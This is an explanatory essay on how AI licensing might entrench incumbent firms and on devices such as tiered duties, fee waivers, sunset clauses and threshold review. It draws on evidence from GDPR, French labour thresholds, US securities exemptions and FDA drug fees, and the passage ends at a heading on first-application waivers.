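# Tiered duties and protections for new entrants in AI licensing

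## How licensing can favour established firms, and the devices meant to prevent it

A licence is permission a firm must obtain before it may develop, deploy or sell something. Governments license airlines, banks, power stations and drug makers, mostly because their failures can hurt people who could not have judged the danger beforehand. Since 2023 legislators, researchers and some company executives have proposed licensing for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time.

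Economists have long worried that licensing rules meant to keep dangerous operators out of a market also exclude others. Incumbents, the firms already established there, may profit from the exclusion whether or not it makes anyone safer. The exclusion harms entrants, the firms trying to join the market or catch up with its leaders. Several devices could reduce these effects: lighter duties for small or low-risk developers, fee waivers, rules that expire, free compliance tools, and regular review of the thresholds between heavy and light duties.

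### What a licence covers and who issues it

A licence authorises something that the law otherwise forbids. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) distinguish licensing from registration by how much the government does before the activity starts. A licensing agency reviews an application, deliberates and may refuse. Under registration, the firm files the required information and proceeds, so that officials know who is doing what and can respond if something goes wrong. Disclosure gives the public information and requires no approval. Under liability, the firm acts without asking permission and pays damages if a court later finds that it caused harm.

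Licensing overlaps with other forms of regulation. Pesticide "registration" in the United States is effectively a licence, because an agency decides whether to grant it by weighing costs and benefits. A disclosure duty can be expensive enough to shut firms out, just as a licence would. Government approval is also a de facto licence when firms treat it as necessary although no law requires it.

An AI licence could attach to a company, a training run or a release. A company licence resembles a bank's. The regulator examines the firm's management and safeguards, and the licence covers whatever the firm then builds. A bill that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced in 2023 proposed company licences for platforms above a set number of users and a set level of sales. Guha and colleagues object that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a firm can release a transformative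 model without first having market power.

Licensing the release is closer to drug approval, since the developer tests a finished model and has to satisfy the regulator before selling it widely. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests that this may come too late for the most dangerous models. Thieves can steal a model before its release, staff and contractors can use it internally for months, and some developers may never intend to release it. The paper therefore suggests a further licence for development, which could make a training run conditional on security measures and a prior risk assessment. The choice matters a good deal to an entrant, because a release licence costs money with each release, while the firm has to pay for a training licence before it has anything to sell.

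The obvious licensor is a government. In the United States, it would face some legal limits. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a 2025 paper on licensing, concludes that free-speech protection for models or their outputs would not rule out regulation, but that due process would require the government to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. An international agency could also regulate firms directly instead of inspecting governments, as the International Seabed Authority does with companies that explore the deep ocean floor for minerals. A single worldwide licensor would let a small firm prepare one application where it might otherwise prepare several, but a refusal would shut the firm out everywhere.

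### Four routes to an incumbent's advantage

Licensing favours established firms most simply through fixed compliance costs, which do not grow with the size of the firm. Suppose a hypothetical licence costs every holder $10 million a year in staff, testing and legal work. A company with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.05% of it on the licence, while a company with revenue of $40 million spends 25%, probably more than its investors would accept. Real costs are less lopsided, because a firm with many models has more to test, and only the fixed part of the cost puts smaller firms at a disadvantage. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of the economist Sam Peltzman's examples of this pattern. One is the testing that American law requires for new drugs, which large firms can afford far more easily than small innovators. The other is the Dodd-Frank banking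 reforms of 2010, whose administrative costs led many smaller banks to leave the business.

Delay hurts entrants even when the application is free. An incumbent can keep selling its current model while it waits for approval of the next one. An entrant that spends $5 million a month and has no product yet needs another $30 million to survive a six-month review. Medicines offer one comparison for how long a review might take. Guha and colleagues cite a median of 2.8 years at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 1986 and 1992, and of 10.1 months for standard applications in 2018. AI moves faster than that. Anderljung and colleagues estimate that DeepMind developed Gopher, a language model that beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on a wide range of tests, about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Developers also update their models constantly, and a licensor would have to decide which updates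 require a new review.

A third advantage comes from familiarity with the regulator. In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (2004), Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues examined 766 new drugs that companies submitted to the FDA from 1979 to 2000. They tested several explanations for why large firms won faster approval, including regulatory capture. They attributed the advantage mainly to the agency's familiarity with large firms from earlier submissions and to its favouring companies that were early to enter the market for a disease. Familiarity increased after a merger, which combined two firms' histories with the agency. Neither effect requires misconduct, and familiarity can speed approval simply because officials who have read many of a company's applications can better judge how far to trust the next one.

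*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models an agency that learns over time and responds to political pressure, and examines whether larger firms might be protected even when producers do not control the regulator. Zucker, in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, finds that the first products in a niche can get easier treatment than later ones, even when the later ones are better. Capture is one possible cause. The other involves consumers, so reducing the industry's influence over the agency would not remove it.

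Regulatory capture is the bending of a regulator or its rules toward the interests of the regulated firms, and people usually think of it as happening through influence over the standard. Such influence need not involve favours, because a regulator with few experts of its own will borrow the industry's, and the incumbents' current practice then becomes the definition of good practice. Existing firms may also win a grandfather clause, which exempts whatever they already operate. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (Yandle, 1999) describes how the 1977 Clean Air Act required every newly built coal-fired power station in America to install costly scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. The rule delighted both producers of dirty eastern coal and most environmental groups.

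### Stigler and Yandle

The theory behind that alliance starts with George Stigler of the University of Chicago. *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) treats regulation as a good that industries buy from politicians with votes and money. Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Firms can seek four things from the state: cash, control over entry, action against substitute products, and fixed prices. Cash appeals least to an industry that newcomers can easily join, because they will share it. Stigler therefore hypothesised that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline to start up since the board's creation in 1938.

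Stigler argued that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, because they have votes and sympathetic legislators. When the United States rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8%. A concession to small firms in a licensing law may therefore have been needed to pass the law, and does not prove that incumbents lost the argument.

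Stigler's evidence on licensing itself was thin. He predicted that American states would license an occupation earlier where it was large and concentrated in cities. He tested this on eleven occupations and conceded that the results were "not robust"; more than half of his coefficients were statistically insignificant. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, add that his pattern fits the opposite theory, that licensing protects the public, about as well, because large cities with many practitioners may be where the public most needs protection from bad ones. The sweeping deregulation of American airlines and trucking a few years later was also hard to reconcile with a theory in which industries keep their barriers to entry.

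Bruce Yandle reached a related conclusion from inside the government. In 1976 he joined a White House council that reviewed proposed regulations. He was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and sometimes feared that the council's economists would succeed in getting rid of them. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they shut legal competitors for a day. Both groups gain, and regulators are content because the laws are easy to administer.

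Yandle's 1999 refinement is more useful for judging an actual bill. He observes that Baptists might back a ban on Sunday *drinking*, but bootleggers would not, because they want less competition and still want their customers to drink. Support for regulation in general is therefore weak evidence of anyone's motives. The details are better evidence: who has to comply, with what, from which date, and who is exempt.

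### Three claims to keep apart

People who invoke these theories against AI licensing often conflate three claims that each need different evidence: that incumbents want the rule, that the rule helps them, and that it is therefore bad.

Lobbying records and public statements are evidence of what firms want, but firms don't always gain from the rules they want. Yandle describes regulated businesses that, once technology changed, were held back by the rules that had protected them. He cites the American telephone monopoly as a case where new inventions offered more than the old privilege did. Firms can also gain from rules they don't want. An essay in ProMarket (2021), the magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, notes that industries have opposed new regulation too often for Stigler's account of how regulation originates to be right. Some of those opponents will have ended up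 with fewer competitors anyway, because they could pay the fixed cost of complying and others could not.

One needs data on entry, investment and market share to show that a rule helped incumbents. To show that the rule was bad, one also needs to estimate the harm it prevented and weigh that against the competition it reduced, because a rule can serve an industry and still leave the public better off than no rule would. Carrigan and Coglianese fault Stigler for assuming, without establishing, that private and public interests conflict. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) likewise warns against concluding from political distortion that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses. If a licence for dangerous models favours incumbents, that is a reason to redesign it when the danger is large, and may be reason enough to drop it when the danger is small.

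### The devices and what they address

Graded duties sort firms or models into tiers, some with heavier duties than others. Lawmakers may separate the tiers with a compute threshold, based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, or an entity threshold, based on a feature of the company such as its revenue or research spending. Tiers address fixed costs most directly, and they also reduce delay if firms in the light tier can skip the review.

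Revenue thresholds create a notch, a sudden jump in cost when a firm crosses the line. Suppose a $10 million licence applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, and a company just below that threshold earns a 10% margin, or about $50 million. Once it crosses, it needs revenue of $600 million to earn the same profit after paying for the licence. Between those two figures, it earns less than it did just below the threshold. Size is also an imperfect guide to danger, since a small firm with a dangerous model would face only the lighter duties.

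A fee waiver exempts a small or first-time applicant from all or part of the regulator's charges. It also reduces fixed costs, but only the part paid to the regulator. If $1 million of the $10 million fixed cost is a fee, waiving it cuts the $40 million company's burden from 25% of revenue to 22.5%. The other $9 million goes on staff, tests and lawyers, which is presumably why Anderljung and colleagues suggest that governments subsidise compliance for smaller organisations.

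Open compliance tools are free tests, templates and software that any firm can use to show it meets a rule. They reduce the cost of preparing evidence. Of the devices listed, they also come closest to remedying unfamiliarity, because a good template shows a newcomer what the agency's staff expect. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) offers some support for this from medicines. It reports that in an FDA programme giving developers of promising drugs extra guidance, less experienced firms cut the time from late-stage trials to application by more than experienced ones did. The risk is that incumbents will write the tools and so steer other firms towards the incumbents' way of doing things.

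A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. It is meant to limit incumbents' influence over the standard, especially how long a standard they have shaped stays in force. Yandle thought full deregulation would be rare because each rule settles a hard political fight, and anyone who wants to reopen it must fight again. Under a sunset clause, the rule's supporters must instead fight to keep it. However, the clause does not change which groups are organised, so a coalition that won the first vote may well win the second.

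Threshold review is a duty to re-examine the line between tiers at set intervals. It guards against small firms drifting into the heavy tier, and against the line staying where it once suited incumbents. Firms drift quickly when the threshold is set in compute. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, a training run at the threshold that used to cost $100 million costs $10 million, and firms a tenth of the size begin to cross it. But Guha and colleagues stress that small models keep improving, so a regulator that uses size as a proxy for capability may have to keep lowering the line. A review done in good faith could therefore add to the burdens on small developers.

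### The opening of the debate, 2023–24

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023, and critics set out the general case against AI licensing within weeks. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2023) argued that no government could enforce it. Malicious developers would ignore the requirement, and catching them would require surveillance of data centres, which would have to become harsher as training became cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, and they put the cost of Falcon, then among the best open language models, at under $1 million. Licensing would gain "a few years" at most. They also argued that it would leave a handful of companies in control of the models on which thousands of applications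 depend, so that one security flaw would affect them all, and would let those companies dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders.

As chair of the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, Tom Wheeler ran a licensing system with more than three million radio spectrum licences. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he recalls that broadcasters' licences originally came with public duties, such as fairness and a diversity of voices, and that these duties eroded at the industry's urging while the privilege remained. He also expected "pirate AI" built on freely available models, much as pirate radio stations run on a laptop and a cheap transmitter. He would keep two parts of Altman's proposal, standards and a dedicated agency to enforce them, but apply the standards to everyone and drop the licence.

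These objections conflict somewhat, because a licence hardly protects incumbents from competition if anyone can train a capable model and escape the law. But they can both be true of different people, since a start-up with investors and customers has to obey a law that an anonymous group can ignore. That would be the worst outcome, and it is a good reason to ask how expensive it is to build the models that any proposal covers.

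Anderljung and colleagues made the fullest case for licensing. Their contributors included staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, firms that such a licence would cover. They start from three features of frontier models: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and capabilities spread quickly to others. Fines would come too late if a model that helps people make biological weapons had already spread, so on this view only requiring permission beforehand would work. They would limit licensing to the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and say it could be excessive for the models of 2023. They also accept that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and want its designers to actively counter this by updating requirements regularly and placing the least possible burden on developers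 with few resources.

Others on that side asked for tiers from the start. Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, a joint statement with the youth group Encode Justice, backs a tiered federal licence like the one Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), are more doubtful about drug approval, the favourite model for such schemes. Drug approval combines a required minimum of experiments with a licence that depends on their results, and they see several ways in which a simple copy would suit frontier AI badly. Guha and colleagues point out that regulators can test a product best when they know what people will use it for, as with crash tests for cars, but a general-purpose model has no particular use. Without an agreed test, the licensor has to rely on judgement, which gives more weight to familiarity and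 to whoever helps write the standard.

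## Privacy, audit and labour rules: measured effects of uniform duties and of size thresholds

Most economic evidence on how compliance costs affect small firms comes from privacy, accounting and labour law, where there are thousands of firms to compare. Unlike a licence, these laws let a firm start work and comply as it goes, so they provide evidence on fixed compliance costs but little on the effects of waiting for permission. They also allow a comparison between a law that treats all firms alike and laws whose duties begin at a certain size.

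### The GDPR, a nearly uniform law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, two years after its enactment. It covers almost every organisation that handles data about people in the EU, including foreign ones. A firm needs a legal ground for using the data, such as consent, and must choose contractors that will protect it. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue. A two-person start-up has largely the same duties as Google, apart from a concession on record-keeping.

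Websites load code from outside vendors for tasks such as placing advertisements and counting visitors. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg recorded which vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. Their paper, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), reports that websites' use of vendors for EU residents fell by 15% in the week after enforcement began. Websites were more likely to keep the top vendors than the rest, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Most of the increase was among vendors that use personal data, and vendors owned by Facebook and Google gained relative share.

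This differs from the simple fixed-cost explanation because the vendors' customers made the choice. A website that cannot investigate twenty obscure vendors has good reason to keep the well-known ones, however much the obscure ones spend on compliance. Lighter duties for small vendors would not change that, and might make it worse if customers took the exemption as a sign of lower standards.

Johnson and colleagues found that by the end of 2018 both changes had faded across the market as a whole, but the effect persisted among advertising vendors, the category that regulators scrutinised most. That pattern is consistent with the law having had an effect. The rebound elsewhere is harder to interpret, because websites may have switched vendors off while their lawyers checked them, or they may have decided that regulators would leave them alone. The study counts websites rather than revenue,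 so it cannot show how much money small vendors lost or whether any closed.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, measured app exit and entry using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave, and that entry of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. They then modelled how users choose apps and how developers decide to enter, and estimated that in the long run the law lowers both total app use and consumer surplus (the value users get beyond what they pay) by about a third.

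These numbers depend on what would have happened in the Play Store without the law. Kollnig and Binns, in a reply hosted by the University of Oxford (2022), object that the study lacks a control condition and a key variable, and so probably overestimates exits. Google owns the store and sets the conditions for listing an app. If it removed neglected apps in the same months, a before-and-after comparison would wrongly count those removals as effects of the law. The fall in entry is less open to this objection, since removing old apps does not stop anyone from uploading a new one, though stricter listing conditions might. Janßen and colleagues also leave the law's privacy benefits out of their estimate, so it measures only the law's harms.

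Databases of venture deals may capture start-ups that never launch a product and so never appear in an app store. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) uses two of them, Crunchbase and VentureXpert, to compare technology deals in the EU with deals in the United States and the rest of the world from 2014 to 2019. After the law took effect in 2018, EU ventures closed fewer deals and raised less money relative to the others. The effect was much smaller between enactment and 2018, when investors already knew the law was coming. The relative decline was larger for newer ventures and for those that worked with data or sold to consumers.

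MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding* reports that an early version of the study found 17.6% fewer EU deals and 39.6% less money per deal. For companies up to three years old, the number of deals fell by 19%. The same version put the aggregate loss at $3.38 million on an average of $23.18 million per week, country and technology category, or about 15%. That is much smaller than the loss of half implied by multiplying the first two figures together. A few large deals account for much of the money in venture capital, so the typical deal may have shrunk far more than the total did. The 15% is therefore the better guide to the total loss, though the larger figures may be closer to what an ordinary start-up experienced.

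The comparison with America can overstate the funding lost in the EU. If an investor moves $1 million from Berlin to Boston, the gap between the EU and American totals widens by $2 million, although total funding is unchanged. A boom in American venture capital would also widen the gap. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, a 2025 follow-up by Jin, Leccese and colleagues, suggests that US investors did pull back from the EU. They became less likely to lead a group of investors in EU ventures or to invest alone, and in completed deals the lead investor tended to be closer to the venture. Lead investors do most of the work of evaluating a company, so a start-up that loses one may find it harder to attract others.

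### The GDPR's concession to small firms

The GDPR's record-keeping exemption for smaller organisations had little effect for years. Organisations must keep a record of their processing of personal data. Mondaq's *European Commission publishes proposals for simplification of the GDPR* explains that Article 30(5) exempts those with fewer than 250 employees, unless the processing is likely to put people's rights at risk, is more than occasional, or involves sensitive data such as criminal convictions. A firm that runs a payroll or keeps a customer list processes data more than occasionally, so nearly all smaller organisations must still keep records.

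In May 2025 the European Commission proposed to exempt organisations with up to 750 employees, except where the processing carries a high risk. The EU's data protection authorities welcomed the simplification and asked for clarifications, according to the EDPB's *Targeted modifications of the GDPR* (2025). Legislators then raised the threshold. Their deal of 9 June 2026, summarised in the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, creates a class of "small mid-caps", which are companies with fewer than 1,000 employees and either a turnover of up to €200 million or a balance sheet of up to €172 million. The European Parliament's *Plenary round-up* (2026) confirms that members adopted the package in November 2026 and that the Council must still formally adopt it.

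According to the European Parliament's *Simplified rules for small “mid-cap” companies*, the package aims to avoid "cliff-edge situations" in which a company's obligations increase drastically once it outgrows the legal definition of a small or medium-sized firm. In *A view from Brussels*, Isabelle Roccia, who heads the European office of a professional association for privacy staff, doubts that the GDPR part will achieve much. She points out that a firm must still work out whether its processing is high-risk, and that a firm that must appoint a data protection officer will usually have to keep the records as well. Many others will keep them anyway, because they need to know what data they hold.

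The official estimates are modest too. První zprávy's *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (2026) reports that the Commission expects the whole package, of which the GDPR change is a small part, to save businesses €380 million a year. The Commission had expected almost 38,000 companies to qualify as small mid-caps under its own lower limits. Even if those companies received all the savings, they would gain about €10,000 each, perhaps a fifth of one employee's annual cost. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the Commission must report on the threshold and its effect on administrative burdens five years after the law enters into force.

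### How wide a notch is

Raising the threshold from 250 to 1,000 employees still leaves a sudden increase in duties, but at a larger firm size. How much this matters depends on how far past the threshold a firm must grow before crossing it is profitable.

Let T be a revenue threshold, F the yearly fixed cost of complying above it, and m the profit margin. A firm just below the line earns mT. A firm above it with revenue R earns mR − F. The larger firm is at least as well off when mR − F ≥ mT, which rearranges to

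R ≥ T + F/m.

With a threshold of $500 million, a cost of $10 million and a margin of 20%, the firm has to reach $550 million in sales to recover the cost, and at a margin of 5% it has to reach $700 million. The notch is therefore widest for firms in competitive, low-margin businesses, which often challenge an incumbent. The relevant margin is the profit on additional sales. A company can lose money overall because of its research spending and still earn 50 cents on each extra dollar of sales, in which case the notch is only $20 million wide.

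A company's growth rate matters as much as its margin. At 3% a year, revenue takes a little over three years to rise from $500 million to $550 million, and managers may well decide to keep it at $500 million. A company that doubles its revenue every year reaches $550 million in about seven weeks. It still pays the $10 million each year, but it would be foolish to stop growing to avoid that cost.

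### French firms with 49 employees

The best-known evidence that some firms stay below a size threshold comes from France, where many labour laws begin to apply at 50 employees. In the years economists have studied most, a firm that reached 50 had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff, and draw up a formal plan before making large redundancies. France had more than twice as many firms with 49 employees as with 50.

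Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used this gap to estimate the cost of the rules from data on French firms between 1995 and 2007. In their model, better managers run bigger firms, and without the rules the number of firms would decline smoothly as size increases. They therefore use the bulge just below 50 employees to infer how many firms stay small to avoid the rules, and the shortage of firms at every size above 50 to measure the cost to larger firms. They estimate that the rules are equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, given how slowly French wages adjust, and at 1.3% if wages could fall freely, so more than half of the larger figure depends on the assumption about wages.

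They estimate that small firms benefit, because these firms avoid the duties and can hire at slightly lower wages, while workers lose most and large firms lose somewhat. A size threshold can therefore shift an advantage from large firms to small ones, as its supporters want, but it also rewards firms for staying small, including some that would have grown to challenge the leaders.

Some firms that seem to have stopped growing may only have under-reported their headcount. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier, two French economists who examined the same thresholds in 2010, found that the drop at 50 employees was much smaller in social security records than in the tax files in which firms reported their own headcount. Firms near the threshold apparently had some freedom in how they counted. The estimated harm to the economy is therefore lower, since a firm that misstates its size has not given up any growth,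 but some firms escape duties that the legislature meant for them.

### American listed companies

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess their own controls over financial reporting, and section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to attest to that assessment. The outside audit is the expensive part, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, repeatedly postponed it for companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outsiders) below $75 million. Congress permanently exempted these companies in 2010. Since 2020 the SEC has also exempted companies with revenue below $100 million if their float is below $700 million. All these companies must still assess their own controls, so the lighter tier removes only the outside check.

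Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that companies with a reason to stay below the $75 million line invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and published more bad news than comparable companies. Bad news lowers the share price, and with it the float. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found clusters of companies just below several float thresholds that took effect between 1992 and 2012. From the size of these clusters, they inferred that disclosure and governance rules cost a median listed company about 4% of its market value. They also concluded that such costs explain only a small part of the fall in American listings, from more than 8,000 in 1996 to about 4,000 in 2024.

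In the JOBS Act of 2012, Congress set a time limit on exemptions for newly listed companies. A newly listed company with revenue below $1 billion became an "emerging growth company", which could skip the section 404(b) audit and disclose less about its accounts and executive pay. The status lasts for up to five years, but ends sooner if the company's revenue reaches $1 billion, if it becomes a "large accelerated filer" (the SEC tier with the strictest requirements, for companies with a public float of $700 million or more), or if it issues more than $1 billion of debt within three years.

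Studies of this on-ramp disagree, partly because they measured different things. Dambra, Field and Gustafson (2015), in *The JOBS Act and IPO Volume*, attributed 21 additional stock market listings a year (a 25% increase) to the law, with the largest effect in biotechnology and pharmaceuticals. Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon (2017), in *The JOBS Act and the Costs of Going Public*, examined 312 companies that used the on-ramp and found no reduction in their legal, accounting or underwriting fees. The larger companies also sold their shares at a deeper discount than similar companies had before the law, presumably because investors wanted compensation for knowing less. Both results can be true if companies valued keeping information from competitors more than they valued lower fees. The discount suggests that under any light tier, entrants that rely on outside capital may face higher funding costs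 because investors have less evidence about them.

In May 2026 the SEC proposed to change all these thresholds. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* describes a plan with two main tiers. A company would enter the heavy tier at a float of more than $2 billion, up from $700 million, and only after reporting to the SEC for 60 months, up from 12. Its float would also have to exceed $2 billion in two successive years, as Mondaq notes, so one good year on the stock market would not change its duties. According to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes to Overhaul the Public-Company Reporting Framework and Reform Registered Offerings*, all other companies would be exempt from the outside audit and could use the reduced disclosures now available to small and newly listed companies.

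About 81% of the domestic companies the SEC analysed would be in the light tier. In a comment letter, Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, supports simplifying the categories but opposes the plan in its current form. Congress designed emerging growth status to be temporary, with set exits, and Georgiev argues that the plan would make it the permanent default for any company below the new threshold. Under the 60-month rule, a company that listed with a float of $50 billion would also have five years in the light tier, although it could afford the audit on its first day. The plan was still a proposal at the end of October 2026.

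### Phasing in, on-ramps and indexing

A legislator who wants a size threshold without a sudden jump in duties can phase in the duties as firms grow, give each firm some time before they apply, or index the threshold to inflation, though these remedies address different problems.

Phasing in the cost can remove the notch. If the $10 million cost rises evenly as revenue grows from $500 million to $700 million, each extra dollar of revenue brings 5 cents of compliance cost. A firm with a 20% margin keeps 15 of its 20 cents, so it always gains by growing. This works only if the phase-in range is wider than the fixed cost divided by the margin (F/m), which is $50 million here. Real duties can rarely be divided this finely, since a firm cannot commission 30% of an audit, for example. A law can instead introduce incident reports at one size, published safety plans at the next and outside audits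 at a third. If each costs the same, this replaces one notch of $50 million with three of about $17 million. The total width is unchanged, but a firm can clear each step with growth of around 3%. Adding steps also makes the rules more complex. The SEC's present system has five overlapping categories, and even Georgiev calls it "sometimes incoherent at the margins".

An on-ramp postpones the cost of compliance. For a firm that discounts the future at 10% a year, paying $10 million a year forever is equivalent to paying $100 million today, and a five-year exemption reduces that to $62 million. Investors in risky young companies use higher discount rates. At 20%, the same exemption reduces the burden from $50 million to $20 million. An on-ramp is therefore worth proportionally more to start-ups than to mature firms, as a protection for entrants should be.

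Whether temporary relief rewards staying small depends on when the relief period starts. If it starts when a firm is founded or listed, staying small does not extend it, but if it starts when the firm crosses a size threshold, the firm still has a reason to stay near that threshold. France took the second approach in 2019, and many duties there now apply only after a firm has exceeded a headcount threshold for five calendar years in a row. One year below the threshold restarts the count, so a firm near 50 employees can gain another five years by shrinking briefly. Granting temporary relief also means assuming that the public can wait for protection. Investors can tolerate five years without an outside audit of a small company's accounts, partly because they can demand a lower share price. An AI model is no safer because its developer is new, and outsiders whom a dangerous model might harm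 have no such remedy.

Indexing a dollar threshold stops inflation from pushing more firms over it each year, but does nothing about the notch. A headcount threshold needs no index. For dollar thresholds, the choice of index can matter more than the decision to index. The SEC set its $700 million threshold in 2005. Adjusted for consumer prices, which have since risen by roughly two-thirds, it would be near $1.2 billion, well short of the proposed $2 billion. Adjusted for American share prices, which have more than quadrupled, it would be above $2.8 billion. Congress indexed the revenue limit for emerging growth companies to consumer prices, with an adjustment every five years, and the limit had reached $1.235 billion by 2022.

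For most regulators, phasing in looks like the best of these options when the duties can be divided, because it removes the reason to stay small and leaves no firm wholly exempt for years. An on-ramp suits duties that protect people who can look after themselves until the duties apply. Indexing takes little effort and can be combined with either.

### How far this carries to AI developers

The French and American studies detect avoidance from a bulge, among thousands of firms, in the number just below a size threshold. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so no such bulge could appear. If one of them trained a model just below a compute threshold, an economist could not tell from the numbers whether it was avoiding the law or had run out of money. But a regulator could ask the company and examine its training plans, which would be impractical with every French firm of 49 employees.

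Revenue thresholds should also matter less in AI than in French manufacturing. The $500 million thresholds in recent American state laws would hold back few developers that are doubling their sales each year. A developer that has raised money but has no revenue yet is far below such a threshold, whatever it builds.

A developer can cross a compute threshold before earning anything, so the formula for the notch does not apply, and the effect of the duty depends on how long the investors' money lasts. A start-up with $60 million that spends $5 million a month can operate for 12 months. If crossing the threshold adds $10 million a year, the money lasts a little over 10 months. For a company with $1 billion to spend on a training run, the same duty adds 1% to the cost and would hardly affect whether it goes ahead. Fixed costs of this size would therefore do little to protect the leaders from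 well-funded rivals, but they could be serious for small developers if falling computing costs brought them over the threshold.

The venture capital study is the most applicable to such developers, because it measured what investors did before most of the companies had much revenue, and young, data-related ventures were among the hardest hit. Its results still overstate the likely effect of a narrow AI licence, because the GDPR reached almost every technology company with European users, while a frontier licence could exempt nearly all start-ups. In another respect they understate the effect, because no GDPR authority had to approve a product before launch. An investor deciding whether to fund a developer under a licensing law would have to allow for months of review and possible refusal, and neither the GDPR studies nor the threshold studies measured the effect of that.

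The behaviour of websites in 2018 probably applies best to AI licensing. Developers sell models to banks, hospitals and software companies, which may have to answer for what the models do and cannot easily test them. If those customers prefer developers whose models have passed the full review, a small developer that is exempt will lose sales, so the exemption will be worth less than the money it saves. A light tier could therefore let small developers volunteer for the full review at a subsidised price.

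French firms near a size threshold had a reason to under-report their headcount and were able to do so. The same problem could arise with compute thresholds, because developers calculate their own training compute. They may have to decide whether to count abandoned runs, the production of synthetic training data, or later fine-tuning. If a law leaves those choices open, developers near the threshold would have an easier way to avoid the heavy tier than building a smaller model.

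## Medicines licensing: fee waivers for small firms and renewal every five years

Medicines law, unlike privacy and audit law, can show how waiting for permission affects new entrants, because a company cannot sell a drug until a regulator approves it. Regulators in the United States and Europe also have decades of experience with some of the measures meant to protect small firms. They waive or postpone fees, European officials give low-cost advice, and the American law that authorises the fees must be renewed every five years.

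### What an American applicant goes through and pays

A company with a new drug starts with laboratory and animal tests, then needs the FDA's consent to test it on people. Phase 1 trials check safety and dosage, usually in a few dozen volunteers. Phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works in patients, and phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The company then submits an application with the results, the proposed label and details of how it will make the drug. FDA staff analyse the data, may inspect the factory, and either approve the drug or send a "complete response letter" listing what is wrong.

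The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), a letter from a large business lobby, calls manufacturing problems a leading cause of FDA refusals to approve drugs, even where the clinical data are strong. Start-ups are more exposed to this than established firms because they are often facing their first factory inspection.

Congress introduced fees for drug reviews in 1992, in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA). FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists the fees for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. An application that needs clinical data costs $4,600,753, and one that does not costs half that. After approval, the company pays $416,857 a year for each product. Each strength of a drug counts as a product, up to five per application, so the company pays about $1.25 million a year in fees for a pill sold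 in three strengths.

By law, application fees supply 20% of the fee revenue and yearly product fees supply 80%, according to a fee notice in the Federal Register. This split already favours entrants, because companies with drugs on the market pay for most of the work of reviewing their future competitors' drugs. If the FDA had to raise the whole sum from the same number of applications, the fee for each would be about $23 million.

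### The waiver for a first application

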